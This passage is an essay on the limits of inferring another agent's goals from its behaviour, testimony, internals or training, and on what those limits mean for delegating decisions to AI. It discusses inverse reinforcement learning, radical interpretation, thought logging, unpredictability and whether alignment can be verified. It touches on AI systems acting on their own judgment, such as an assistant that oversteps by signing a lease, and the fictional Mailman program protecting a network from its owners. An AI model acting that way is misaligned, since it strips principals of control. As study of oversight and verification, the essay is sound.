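# The limits of knowing another agent's goals from outside, and what they mean for delegating to AI

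## What does it mean to know another agent's goals, and why does delegation raise the question?

To delegate is to hand a decision to someone or something else, as an investor does with a fund manager or a driver with a navigation program. The person or body that hands over the decision is the principal. A principal needs the agent to be competent and to pursue the right goals. Competence often shows in results, but goals are harder to check because nobody sees them directly. Anyone who must infer an agent's goals from evidence is an outside observer. Philosophers, economists and psychologists study this inference, and AI researchers have tried to build machines that do it.

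Ana walks to work every morning by the long road, although a shorter one would get her there ten minutes sooner. A neighbour who sees her pass could explain the detour in at least four ways. She may enjoy the walk, wrongly believe that the short road is closed, be avoiding someone who lives on it, or be following a habit that she would drop if she noticed it.

A goal here means what an agent is disposed to bring about across varied circumstances, not everything it happens to cause. Ana wears down her shoes every morning, but she would not walk further to do it. In all four stories she does the same thing on an ordinary morning, so the way to tell them apart is to ask what she would do if something changed. If the neighbour mentions that both roads are open, the Ana with the false belief switches the next day, while the Ana who enjoys the walk and the Ana who is avoiding someone carry on as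 before. If the person on the short road moves away, only the Ana who was avoiding that person has a new reason to change. For the Ana with the habit, hearing "you always go the long way round" might be enough to make her change.

The false-belief story also shows that an action is an error when it fails by the agent's own standard, not an observer's. Ana wants to get to work quickly, but she takes the detour because she wrongly believes the short road is closed. The case where she takes it out of habit is less clear. One could call it an error, since Ana would agree on reflection that she was wasting ten minutes. One could also say that she has come to want the familiar walk itself, so the neighbour's remark would change her goals rather than correct them. The neighbour could watch her for years and still not know which description is right.

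### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give these ideas a mathematical form. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that gives the agent's action (or its probabilities of acting) in every situation, including situations that have never come up. A reward function, $R$, is a numerical scoring of situations and actions, and it represents the goal. Nobody has to suppose that Ana carries a table of numbers in her head. Between the two sits a planner, $p$: the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. In symbols,

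$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner $p$ includes all of Ana's false beliefs, biases and lapses of attention. The neighbour sees part of her behaviour $\pi$ and wants to know her goal $R$, but several different pairs of $p$ and $R$ would send Ana down the long road. Ana might give pleasant walks a high score and plan sensibly, or give arriving early a high score and plan as if the short road were shut. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer cannot separate the goal from the error using behaviour alone, and must add a normative assumption about what counts as the agent's goal or as its mistake.

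A common shortcut is to assume that people choose what they want apart from some random slips. In the standard version, the probability of an action rises with its expected utility (the average value of its results to the agent):

$$P(\text{action}) \propto e^{\alpha \times \text{expected utility}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. With $\alpha = 0$ the choices are random, and with a very large $\alpha$ the agent almost never slips. Apply this to Ana. If she preferred the short road, then on this model she would take the long one less than half the time, and the chance of her taking it on twenty mornings in a row would be below one in a million. The observer would therefore conclude, with great confidence, that Ana prefers the long road. If she has simply got it wrong about the closure, that confident conclusion is false. Her mistake is the same every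 morning, so more mornings don't average it out.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that allows for such systematic mistakes and tested it on a case much like Ana's. A figure on a grid walks to a vegetarian café by a longer route than it needs to. It may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that the shop was closed, or avoiding a doughnut shop that would have tempted it, or the route may simply reflect a preference. The researchers asked 40 people to explain the walk in their own words. The same three kinds of explanation scored highest with people and in the model, and false beliefs and preferences scored higher than temptation.

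Background knowledge changed how people explained the walker's choice. In another experiment, 120 people rated ready-made explanations of walks like this one after learning that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before. For the long route, they now gave the highest rating to the explanation that the walker was avoiding temptation. In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker end up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and 54 per cent of them still thought the walker preferred the café (the model gave this a probability of 59 per cent). With a margin of error of seven points, that is hardly a firm majority, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply infer the strongest preference from the most frequent choice. The experiments can't show whether anybody was right, because the standard was human judgement, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard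 as a priority.

### What an observer can go on, and how much is enough

The neighbour has only watched. There are other sources, and it helps to sort them into four kinds:

- **Behaviour.** What the agent does, in ordinary conditions or in conditions that the observer has arranged. The neighbour could put up a sign saying that the short road is open.
- **Testimony.** What the agent states about itself. The neighbour could ask Ana why she goes that way.
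- **Internal workings.** The machinery that produces the behaviour: a brain, or the numbers inside a neural network.
- **History of formation.** How the agent came to be as it is. If the council dug up the short road in the month when Ana started her job, the false belief and the habit both become more likely. For an AI system the history is its training.

How much an observer needs to know about an agent depends on what the observer will use the knowledge for. The most there is to know is the total mind, which is everything that determines what an agent would want, believe and do in any situation, including what the agent cannot report. Few decisions require anything close to that. A colleague who wants to start a meeting when Ana arrives needs to know only that she takes the long road and how long it takes her, not which of the four Anas she is. A friend choosing a flat for her does need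 to know whether she likes the walk. Someone with authority over all her affairs, for example after an accident, would need to know much more, including about situations she had never faced.

So ignorance that does no harm in the colleague's case could lead to the wrong flat in the friend's. The two cases differ partly in the agent's reach, the range of actions and situations open to it. The friend can sign a lease, while the colleague can only book a room.

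### Two directions of inference

When a machine makes the decision, it has to infer what people want, and people have to infer what it will pursue.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million recorded routes. Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Here the reward function scores each stretch of road, and an optimiser finds the route with the best total. An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions for those that score highest on a stated objective. Worldwide, the system's driving routes matched the driver's actual route exactly in 49.6 per cent of cases, against 42.8 per cent for a version with penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. The system captures far less than a driver's whole mind and often misses the exact route,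 but it is still useful because a driver who gets a slightly different road loses little and can ignore the advice.

In one example from Nottingham, the map data marked a road that drivers preferred as private property because it has a gate, although nobody ever closes the gate. The data therefore gave the road a heavy penalty, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. Drivers kept using the gated road, so the system learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reverses Ana's situation, because here the observer has the false belief that a road is closed. The learned reward improved the recommended route, but it is an odd account of what drivers want, since presumably no driver is especially fond of the fifty yards around a gate. The reward compensated for a mistake in the map, and a reader who took it for a preference would misunderstand the drivers.

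The researchers accept that some of their learned rewards will not reflect what users truly prefer, even though they worked hard to remove poor routes from the data. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of those people may have been following the program's earlier advice.

Inferring a machine's goals is the opposite problem, and it starts from different evidence. An engineer can read a route planner's objective in its code, but nobody writes a large neural network's goals by hand. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and the finished system may be disposed to bring about something other than what they rewarded. Such a system is in some ways easier to study than Ana, because its developers can copy it, run it again from the same starting point and record every number inside it. But a neighbour who guesses at Ana's reasons can draw on being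 a person herself, which helps her much less when the agent is a network.

Delegating to an AI requires it to infer the person's goals well enough, and the person to infer the AI's goals well enough. Suppose Ana lets an AI assistant find her a new flat. The assistant has seen her walks and has to judge whether she would miss them. Ana has to judge whether it is looking for the flat she would like best or, for instance, the one she will accept soonest. Evans and colleagues also link delegation to goals, saying that people will have to be willing to hand some choices to AI systems, which requires the systems to act reliably on people's preferences. Their own work deals with how systems learn those preferences, but a system could learn them perfectly and still not act on them.

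### Minsky's warnings

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, linked delegation to unclear goals in the early 1980s, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names*. The threat in the story is a program called the Mailman. Government researchers had written its core to protect computer systems whatever mistakes the operators made. A forgotten copy grew for years and then began protecting the network from everyone, including its owners. One character remarks that it was only doing what its designers had built it to do.

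Minsky expected that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would express their intentions, by gestures and examples among other means, and other programs would work out the details. He saw three dangers in this. His wording needs some care with dates, because he reworked the text. The web copy, Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984), bears the date 1 October 1984 along with a note that the web version was "considerably revised". (Kirkus Reviews puts the original in 1983; the edition that carried it first came out in November 1984, according to Author Wars' entry for *True Names*.)

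Minsky warned that the more freedom we give a servant to choose its methods, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that we may find out too late that the servant misread our goals. An assistant told to shorten Ana's commute could suggest a shorter route, but if it can also sign leases, it could move her to a home closer to work. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had already given a related warning about the purposes people put into machines.

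Another danger is self-deception. Minsky thought that people see little of their own minds, and that they flatter themselves by imagining a pure inner self whose wishes are all in order and merely hard to put into words. The printed afterword and another early text, Minsky's *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984), both reject this picture. His bluntest statement of the point, "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", appears only in the revised web copy, so it is safer not to date that sentence to 1984.

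Read literally, that sentence makes a stronger claim than the neighbour's puzzle does. The neighbour faces underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts of Ana's goals, one of which may be true. More evidence can help with that. But if Ana's goals are themselves ambiguous, there may be indeterminacy, meaning that no fact settles which account is true, and then more evidence cannot help.

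Minsky said the ultimate risk comes from programs that pursue goals and also improve themselves. He expected people to build them partly for power and partly out of laziness, to save the effort of working out what they want. He suggested that a person offered three wishes might well begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" He warned that the slightest careless accident of design could lead machines that powerful to put their own goals ahead of ours, perhaps with the kindest of purposes. His illustrations are all stories, from the Sorcerer's Apprentice to HAL, which make the danger easy to picture but don't show that it is real, and he gives no estimate of how likely such an accident is.

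### The argument in three steps

Put together, these concerns suggest an argument about delegating to AI:

1. An outside observer may be unable to know, or to write down, everything that another agent wants.
2. An optimiser that works from an incomplete statement of goals can therefore do harm, because it searches for whatever scores highest on the statement, and that may be bad for something the statement leaves out.
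3. So safety may have to rest partly on self-constraint, meaning limits that the system keeps to in its own choices whatever goal it is pursuing, and partly on retained human judgement, meaning that people go on making certain decisions or can overrule them.

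## Can an outside observer know or predict a whole mind?

The claim that an outside observer cannot know everything another agent wants could mean that the observer cannot work out what the agent believes and wants, or that the observer cannot predict what the agent will do. An observer may be able to do one without the other. The neighbour can predict that Ana will take the long road tomorrow without knowing why, and a friend who knows exactly what Ana likes may have no idea what she will bring home from a jumble sale.

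### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

An older doubt comes before either of these, about how the neighbour knows that Ana has a mind at all. John Stuart Mill answered it in the nineteenth century with an argument from analogy. I know that in my own case pain comes between the injury and the cry. Other people have bodies like mine and cry out after similar injuries, so they presumably feel pain too. Critics reply that this generalises from a single case. Philosophers who study interpretation mostly set this dispute aside and assume that Ana has beliefs and desires. They ask whether the facts available to an observer settle which ones she has.

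W. V. Quine gave a pessimistic answer for language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but that requires translating "the same", and a different translation of that phrase can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other. He also held that there is no further fact about which manual is right, so translation is indeterminate even with all the possible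 evidence.

Donald Davidson took up the problem in the 1970s and called it "radical interpretation". His interpreter starts from a speaker's behaviour and has to work out what the speaker believes and what their words mean at the same time. If Ana utters an unknown sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can guess that it means "it is raining", but only by assuming that she has noticed the rain. Davidson justifies this assumption with his principle of charity, which is to interpret people so that most of what they believe is true.

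Davidson later added desires to his account of interpretation. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) explain in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, his interpreter first observes which sentences a speaker would prefer to be true, without yet knowing what they mean. The interpreter uses the pattern of these preferences to identify a connective meaning "not both", which can be used to define "and", "or" and "not". The interpreter then uses decision theory to work out which sentences the speaker holds true, and the principle of charity to work out what they mean. Davidson thought that any remaining disagreement between interpretations would be as harmless as the difference between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, but his critics doubt that it is so superficial.

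David Lewis gave his interpreter much more information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) quotes Lewis describing the task as taking the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and "solv[ing] for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. The physical facts cover Karl's brain, his movements, his past and what he would have done had things gone differently. Of the four kinds of evidence set out earlier, Lewis's interpreter has complete access to behaviour, internal workings and history of formation, but gets testimony only as sounds that still need interpreting.

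To take what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer to take her undefended queen, even though she knows nothing about its code. For Dennett, a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in rich detail has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. We can therefore take the stance towards machines without first settling questions about their inner lives. It also follows that if two sets of beliefs and desires predict a system equally well, there may be no fact about which set is correct.

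### When a belief makes up for a desire

All four philosophers face the difficulty that behaviour comes from beliefs and desires working together. Suppose that Ana has applied for two jobs, one in London and one in Copenhagen, and would be more pleased to hear that she had got the London one. Let utility measure how welcome a piece of news would be to her, with zero for news that tells her nothing. Here are two accounts of Ana, with made-up numbers:

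| Account | Job | Probability she gives it | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Ana | London | 0.40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Optimistic Ana | Copenhagen | 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Ambitious Ana | London | 0.20 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Ambitious Ana | Copenhagen | 0.24 | 5 | 1.2 |

Optimistic Ana thinks she is likelier to get the London job, and ambitious Ana thinks she is likelier to get the Copenhagen one. If $P$ and $U$ are optimistic Ana's probability and utility for some piece of news, then ambitious Ana's are

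$$P' = P\left(1 - \tfrac{U}{20}\right), \qquad U' = \frac{U}{1 - U/20}.$$

Multiplying them cancels the factor in brackets, so the products stay the same. A larger $U$ also always gives a larger $U'$. Applying the rule to every piece of news that Ana has a view on leaves her whole ranking unchanged. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which treats preferences as attitudes to news in this way, the two Anas would continue to have the same preferences whatever they learned next. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make the same point with an example of someone who has views about snow in the two cities. You can't tell from her preferences which snowfall she thinks is more likely.

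One way to avoid this problem within Jeffrey's theory is to assume that Ana's utilities have no upper or lower limit. The rule works only because nothing has a utility of 20 or more for optimistic Ana; above that, it would produce negative probabilities. Without limits, no rule of this kind would work, and her preferences would fix her probabilities. But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unbounded preferences, and it would be odd if having beliefs at all required them.

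The difference between the two accounts doesn't matter for predicting Ana's choices, but it does matter for an assistant acting on her behalf. Suppose the assistant knows the job market better than she does, and has time to raise her chance of either the London job by ten percentage points or the Copenhagen job by thirty, in each case in place of something she is neutral about. For optimistic Ana, the London plan is worth $0.1 \times 10 = 1.0$ and the Copenhagen plan $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, so the assistant should work on Copenhagen. For ambitious Ana, the figures are 2.0 and 1.5, so it should work on London. Offering her gambles at stated odds would help the assistant tell which account is right only if it could assume that she believes the odds, and her beliefs are part of what it is trying to find out.

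### The trilemma

Decision theorists have long known of this ambiguity, and several have found ways to remove it. Their tool is the representation theorem, a proof that if an agent's preferences obey certain conditions, then some probabilities and utilities reproduce them. Interpretation would then look simple. One would read preferences off behaviour and let the theorem deliver the beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do this job. Their argument has five premises:

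1. There is a fact about what Ana believes and wants, and interpretation succeeds only if it finds that fact.
2. The interpreter may use only physical facts and general principles of interpretation, since anything else would assume part of the answer.
3. The theorem's conditions must hold of every agent that has beliefs and desires, because on this approach they help to define what beliefs and desires are.
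4. The theorem must deliver the correct probabilities and utilities and rule out rivals that disagree with them.
5. Every existing theorem fails at least one of these demands.

A theorem has the problem of underdetermination if it allows several incompatible answers, inapplicability if no ordinary person meets its conditions, and inaccessibility if it needs information that no interpreter could get from the physical facts.

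Jeffrey's theorem, on which Davidson and Lewis both drew, does not settle which of the two accounts of Ana is correct. In Davidson's version, this also affects translation. Suppose one account gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. If Ana holds a sentence true when its probability is above one half, the accounts differ on which sentences she holds true. The principle of charity takes those sentences as its data, so the accounts can lead to different translations of her language.

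Leonard Savage obtained unique probabilities by also requiring Ana to have preferences among "constant acts", which bring the same result whatever happens. Such an act would have to give her exactly the same outcome whether a meteorite killed everyone next year or humanity survived another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later reduced the requirement to two constant acts, but that doesn't help if nobody could perform them. Savage's theorem therefore doesn't apply to ordinary people. It also faces the problem of inaccessibility, because the theorist lists the acts and has no guarantee that Ana divides up her options in the same way.

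James Joyce added to Jeffrey's theory a basic relation of being more confident in one thing than another. This singles out one set of probabilities, but Joyce never meant the relation to follow from preferences, so someone who knows only an agent's preferences cannot find it. Richard Bradley instead added preferences between conditionals. For example, a diner might prefer learning "if there is chicken, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer." A host can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no offer makes her choose between the two conditionals, so an observer cannot learn this preference from her choices.

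Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the problem lies in what decision theory is being asked to do, because conditions weak enough to hold of everyone tend to be too weak to single out one answer. They don't claim to have ruled out every possible decision theory, but their survey supports them well on the existing theorems. Whether the survey harms radical interpretation as a whole depends on how much people expected the theorems to establish.

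### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, answers that Lewis wanted them to do very little. On Elliott's reading, Lewis thought beliefs and desires are whichever inner states play the roles that everyday psychology gives them. An observer identifies these states partly by "fit", which means that a state counts as a certain system of beliefs and desires only if it would lead to suitable behaviour after any evidence that might come in. For example, Karl can be afraid of clowns even though the circus never comes to town, because he would run if it did.

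Lewis conceded that fit alone leaves the content of the states badly underdetermined. He therefore added "principles of humanity", which favour attitudes that make sense for someone who has lived the life this person has lived. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, with nothing further behind it, is not a serious candidate. These principles might well decide between the two Anas. If the London firm has told her that it is interviewing five equally strong candidates, a probability of 0.20 fits her evidence and 0.40 looks like wishful thinking. (She may be a wishful thinker, of course, which is why Lewis treated such presumptions as open to defeat.)

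This changes how the trilemma applies. Elliott distinguishes the conditions of a decision theory from the usually stronger conditions that a theorem needs to guarantee a unique answer. Ordinary people don't have to meet the theorem's conditions, because Lewis's account doesn't require preferences to settle everything. Lewis also didn't expect people to be ideally rational, only rational enough to make sense.

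Elliott also criticises the inference from choices to preferences. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. Taking away the option of changing lanes might not reveal his second preference, because Karl would have to learn that he couldn't change lanes. He might then suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop, even though he ranked stopping last before he learned of the restriction. An observer who wants to know Karl's preferences has to keep track of his evidence as well as his choices.

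Elliott's defence of Lewis is persuasive, and it shows that the trilemma doesn't refute every form of radical interpretation. But it relies on the principles of humanity, which an observer has to assume rather than infer from the evidence. They play the same part as the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer must add. Lewis only sketched these principles, and said that he was offering a recipe for analyses, not the analyses themselves. They also suit human beings best. Elliott supposes that Lewis would have let Martians have basic desires unlike ours, which makes it harder to rule out that a Martian wants a saucer of mud.

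### Reading beliefs and goals inside an AI system

An AI system resembles the Martian in some ways, but developers can record nearly everything about its computation, which is what radical interpreters always wanted. Chalmers builds on this in his version of the task, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter has to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its algorithm, its internal states and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Propositional attitudes are attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards propositions, the things that sentences express.

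Much work on the insides of neural networks looks for concepts, but Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough. If an observer finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even identifying a whole proposition doesn't show what attitude the system takes toward it. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be trying to cause one, and these two cases call for very different responses.

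Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim. One system would read an AI system's computational states and keep a running list of the AI system's attitudes. In his example, the log for a chess program would record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. The log could not be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. It would have to be limited to the active or important attitudes. Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes, which don't require one. Even a thermostat can have a goal temperature in this sense.

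Working out what the numbers in a network represent requires a theory of what makes a state mean what it does. Most such theories appeal to information or to use. A state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are around, according to the first principle, or if it leads to cat-directed behaviour, according to the second. Chalmers thinks that neither principle is enough by itself, because information works poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy and use tends to leave several interpretations open. He accepts that nobody has anything close to a complete theory. He also notes that present methods for examining networks work better for belief-like states than for goals, which are what a principal would most like to see.

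*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises Quine's worry against this programme. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. The log would then have no single sequence of thoughts to recover. Its contents would depend on choices the interpreter had made beforehand, and it would be a useful device relative to that interpreter. The abstract leaves two responses: giving up the idea that the best interpretation fixes the attitudes, or finding constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

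Chalmers could take the first way out, since he treats interpretation-based theories as one family among several, and the information principle ties some states to the world whatever the interpreter prefers. But this won't always be enough. If Ana were a job-seeking program, we would again face the question of whether it is optimistic or ambitious, at least if nothing inside it stored probabilities separately from utilities. If something did, its internal workings could settle the question even though its choices don't. This is a reason to look inside a system, but also not to assume beforehand that every system stores a separate goal.

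### Predicting an agent that doesn't want to be predicted

A principal who skips interpretation and simply tries to predict an agent may still fail. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if every event has a cause. Suppose Ana hears about her neighbour's interest in her walks and wants, above all, to do the opposite of whatever he predicts. Suppose also that he has all the data, scientific laws and computing power he needs. Nothing seems to stop Ana from having them too. She can then repeat his calculation, find out that he expects her to take the long road, and take the short one. His prediction fails, even though we assumed he had everything he needed to get it right.

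David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument leaves out computing time. To predict Ana, the neighbour must work out the result of her calculation, which is itself about his. However long one of them has, some longer time might be enough for the other, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough at once. If the neighbour has enough time to predict Ana, she may lack the time to find out what he has predicted. Either of them might therefore succeed, and Scriven's case doesn't show that prediction is impossible.

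Around the same time, Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, made a different point about predictions that the agent gets to see. The neighbour might write "long road" on a card, seal it in an envelope and turn out to be right. If he shows Ana the card, reading it changes the brain whose state he used in his calculation. Sometimes he could allow for this change and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. But because that prediction assumes her belief, it might well be false if she refused to believe it, and then she would not have been mistaken to refuse. MacKay concluded that no complete description of her coming choice has an unconditional claim on her agreement. His argument limits what anyone can tell Ana in advance, but it doesn't rule out a correct prediction that stays sealed until she has chosen.

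Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a similar example that doesn't involve free will. No map of a road still under construction will be accurate if the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A related problem arises when two agents each try to predict the other by running a copy of the other's reasoning. Each copy contains a further copy, so neither calculation ends.

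An agent that acts randomly can be hard to predict even for an observer who knows its policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each shape at random with equal probability gives her opponent nothing to exploit. He can know those probabilities exactly and still be unable to predict her next throw. Knowing the probabilities is enough for many purposes, though. An insurer, for example, doesn't need to know which houses will burn down.

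Even an agent that isn't trying to hide anything can be too large for an observer to model fully. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a model of the world that is accurate in every detail. An observer has the same problem with a mind of similar size, because it would need room for a full copy of that mind and for its own reasoning about it. But the observer may not need a full copy. People predict one another with coarse models that leave out individual neurons. However, an observer who has a correct compact description of a system, such as its code, may still be able to work out only some of the consequences.

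An AI system's developers can avoid the notebook problem by running a second copy on the same input and watching what it does. The copy will do what the original would do if they also reproduce its random choices and the computation is exactly repeatable. But each run covers only one situation, so developers can't use this method to learn what the system would do in situations nobody has thought to run, which a safety guarantee would have to cover.

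### Is alignment undecidable?

Some researchers have claimed that such a guarantee is mathematically impossible. They base this claim on the halting problem, the question of whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer this question correctly for every program and input.

The proof uses an agent much like Scriven's Ana. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. One could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". Either answer about that program would be wrong. Lewis and Richardson's objection doesn't help here, because the checker must eventually finish and the program has no deadline, so it can run until the checker gives its answer.

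In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. He proved that, for any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no checker can tell correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever delete the user's files could also solve the halting problem, which nothing can do. To find out whether a program stops, we could write a new program that first runs it, sealed off so that it can't touch anything, and then deletes the files. The new program deletes the files if and only if the one inside it stops, so checking the new program for deletion would tell us whether the original stops. The theorem applies to what a program does, not how it is written, so a checker can still easily count lines of code.

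*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports several related results, including a proof by Agarwal (2026) that no general procedure can decide whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs, if the system can run arbitrary programs. "Never acts against its users' wishes" looks like such a property, once someone has defined it exactly. Agarwal also argues that finitely many observations cannot in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about a monitor that would have to decide, while a powerful system was running, whether the system's next action would cause harm.

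These results rule out only a single method that works for every program, and a principal usually has one particular system to worry about. For that system there is a true answer, and people may be able to prove it. A checker that replies "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and is never wrong when it gives either of the first two answers, is also consistent with Rice's theorem. Its users could refuse to deploy any system it couldn't classify. Its usefulness would depend on how often it answered "can't tell".

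Particular cases can still be very hard. A short program could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the user's files if it found one. Whether that program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century, so a sensible principal would choose a different program.

Developers can often choose a different program, which is why designing for checkability matters. A program with no open-ended loops, for example, always stops. A developer can also put a small, simple gate between a complicated system and the world, and have the gate pass only commands from a short approved list. The developer can then prove, without understanding the system behind the gate, that the gate never passes a payment order. This guarantee covers payment orders but not the system's goals, and the system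 could still do damage with the commands on the list.

Ordinary feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, also always finish. For them the question is decidable, but answering it can take a great deal of computation. Großmann cites a result by Katz and colleagues (2017) that checking even simple properties of one common type of network is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues verified several properties of real networks built to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks were tiny compared with a language model, with 300 internal units each, and the properties were easy to state exactly. The work therefore shows that useful proofs are possible even though the general problem is NP-complete, but not that they would scale to much larger networks.

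Real computers have limited memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, and one could in principle go through all their possible states. In practice there are far too many, since even a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states. Großmann acknowledges that the worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. His stronger conclusion, that guarantees across open-ended conditions are generally infeasible, is plausible for today's large models, but it rests more on their size, their open-ended uses and the difficulty of specifying what one wants than on undecidability.

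### Which of these limits are limits in principle?

Quine's argument and the objection that thought logs are relative to the interpreter are both about indeterminacy. Both depend on the premise that nothing beyond the best interpretations fixes what a speaker means or a system wants. Anyone who rejects that premise, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do for the purposes of their argument, will conclude only that the evidence underdetermines which of the rival interpretations is correct. Lewis took a middle position, expecting the full set of constraints to settle most questions. Where they didn't, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, he thought the person's own attitudes might be unsettled too.

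The arguments about prediction mostly concern practical difficulty. After Lewis and Richardson's reply, Scriven's case depends on who has more computing time, and an observer too small to model everything often doesn't need to. MacKay's point is separate, because it concerns what happens when an observer shares a prediction, not whether the observer can make one.

Rice's theorem shows that no method can always determine whether a program has a given nontrivial behavioral property, even though the question has a definite answer for each program and the code and its input contain everything relevant. The theorem is therefore hard to classify as a case of either indeterminacy or missing evidence. For a single system, this limit usually becomes a practical difficulty, which may be slight or insurmountable depending on how people built the system.

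Even a complete list of Ana's preferences would not have told her assistant how much more she wanted one job than the other. The assistant needed to know that, though it didn't need to know her whole mind. This may be the least dramatic limit and also the one that matters most for delegation.

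## How much do an agent's choices reveal about its goals?

Economists have long tried to infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s under the name "revealed preference". If Ana buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she reveals that she likes tea at least as much. If her purchases are consistent, an economist can work out how she ranks her options without asking her. This works only if she chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann consider rationality an acceptable approximation in many cases, but they point out that someone who misses a goal she could have reached may not have wanted to miss it.

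Walking to work differs from buying tea because it is a series of choices, each of which affects the next. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the Google Maps researchers applied to drivers, deals with series like this. The observer describes the environment as a set of states (places, for example), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now, so a low $\gamma$ describes an impatient agent. Given the environment and the agent's policy in it, the task is to find a reward function $R$ for which that policy achieves the highest possible expected value of

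$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Ana's policy is enough for an observer who only wants to predict what she will do in familiar conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why that is often not enough, using an argument that Robert Lucas made about economic models in 1976. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a rule that fits past behaviour may fail when a government changes those circumstances. If a new bus line opens, the neighbour can't predict whether Ana will take the bus just by knowing that she takes the long road, but knowing what she wants from the journey might help.

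The task also assumes that a reward function can represent Ana's goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions her preferences must meet for this to be true. She must be able to compare any two courses of events, although she may be indifferent between them. Her preferences must not be circular. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. For any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the middle one. Finally, adding a given step at the start of two futures must scale the difference in their value to her by the same factor, whatever those futures are. If her preferences meet all five, a reward for each step can represent them, and only the reward's scale is arbitrary. If Ana has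 no view on whether a beautiful walk is worth being late for, no reward function represents her preferences exactly, and watching her for longer won't produce one.

### Rewards that no choice can tell apart

Suppose that Ana does have a reward function, that she never makes a mistake, and that the neighbour sees what she does in every state. He still can't tell which reward function she has.

The simplest alternative is a reward that gives everything the same score. If Ana gets 3 points whatever she does, the long road is as good as the short one. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out.

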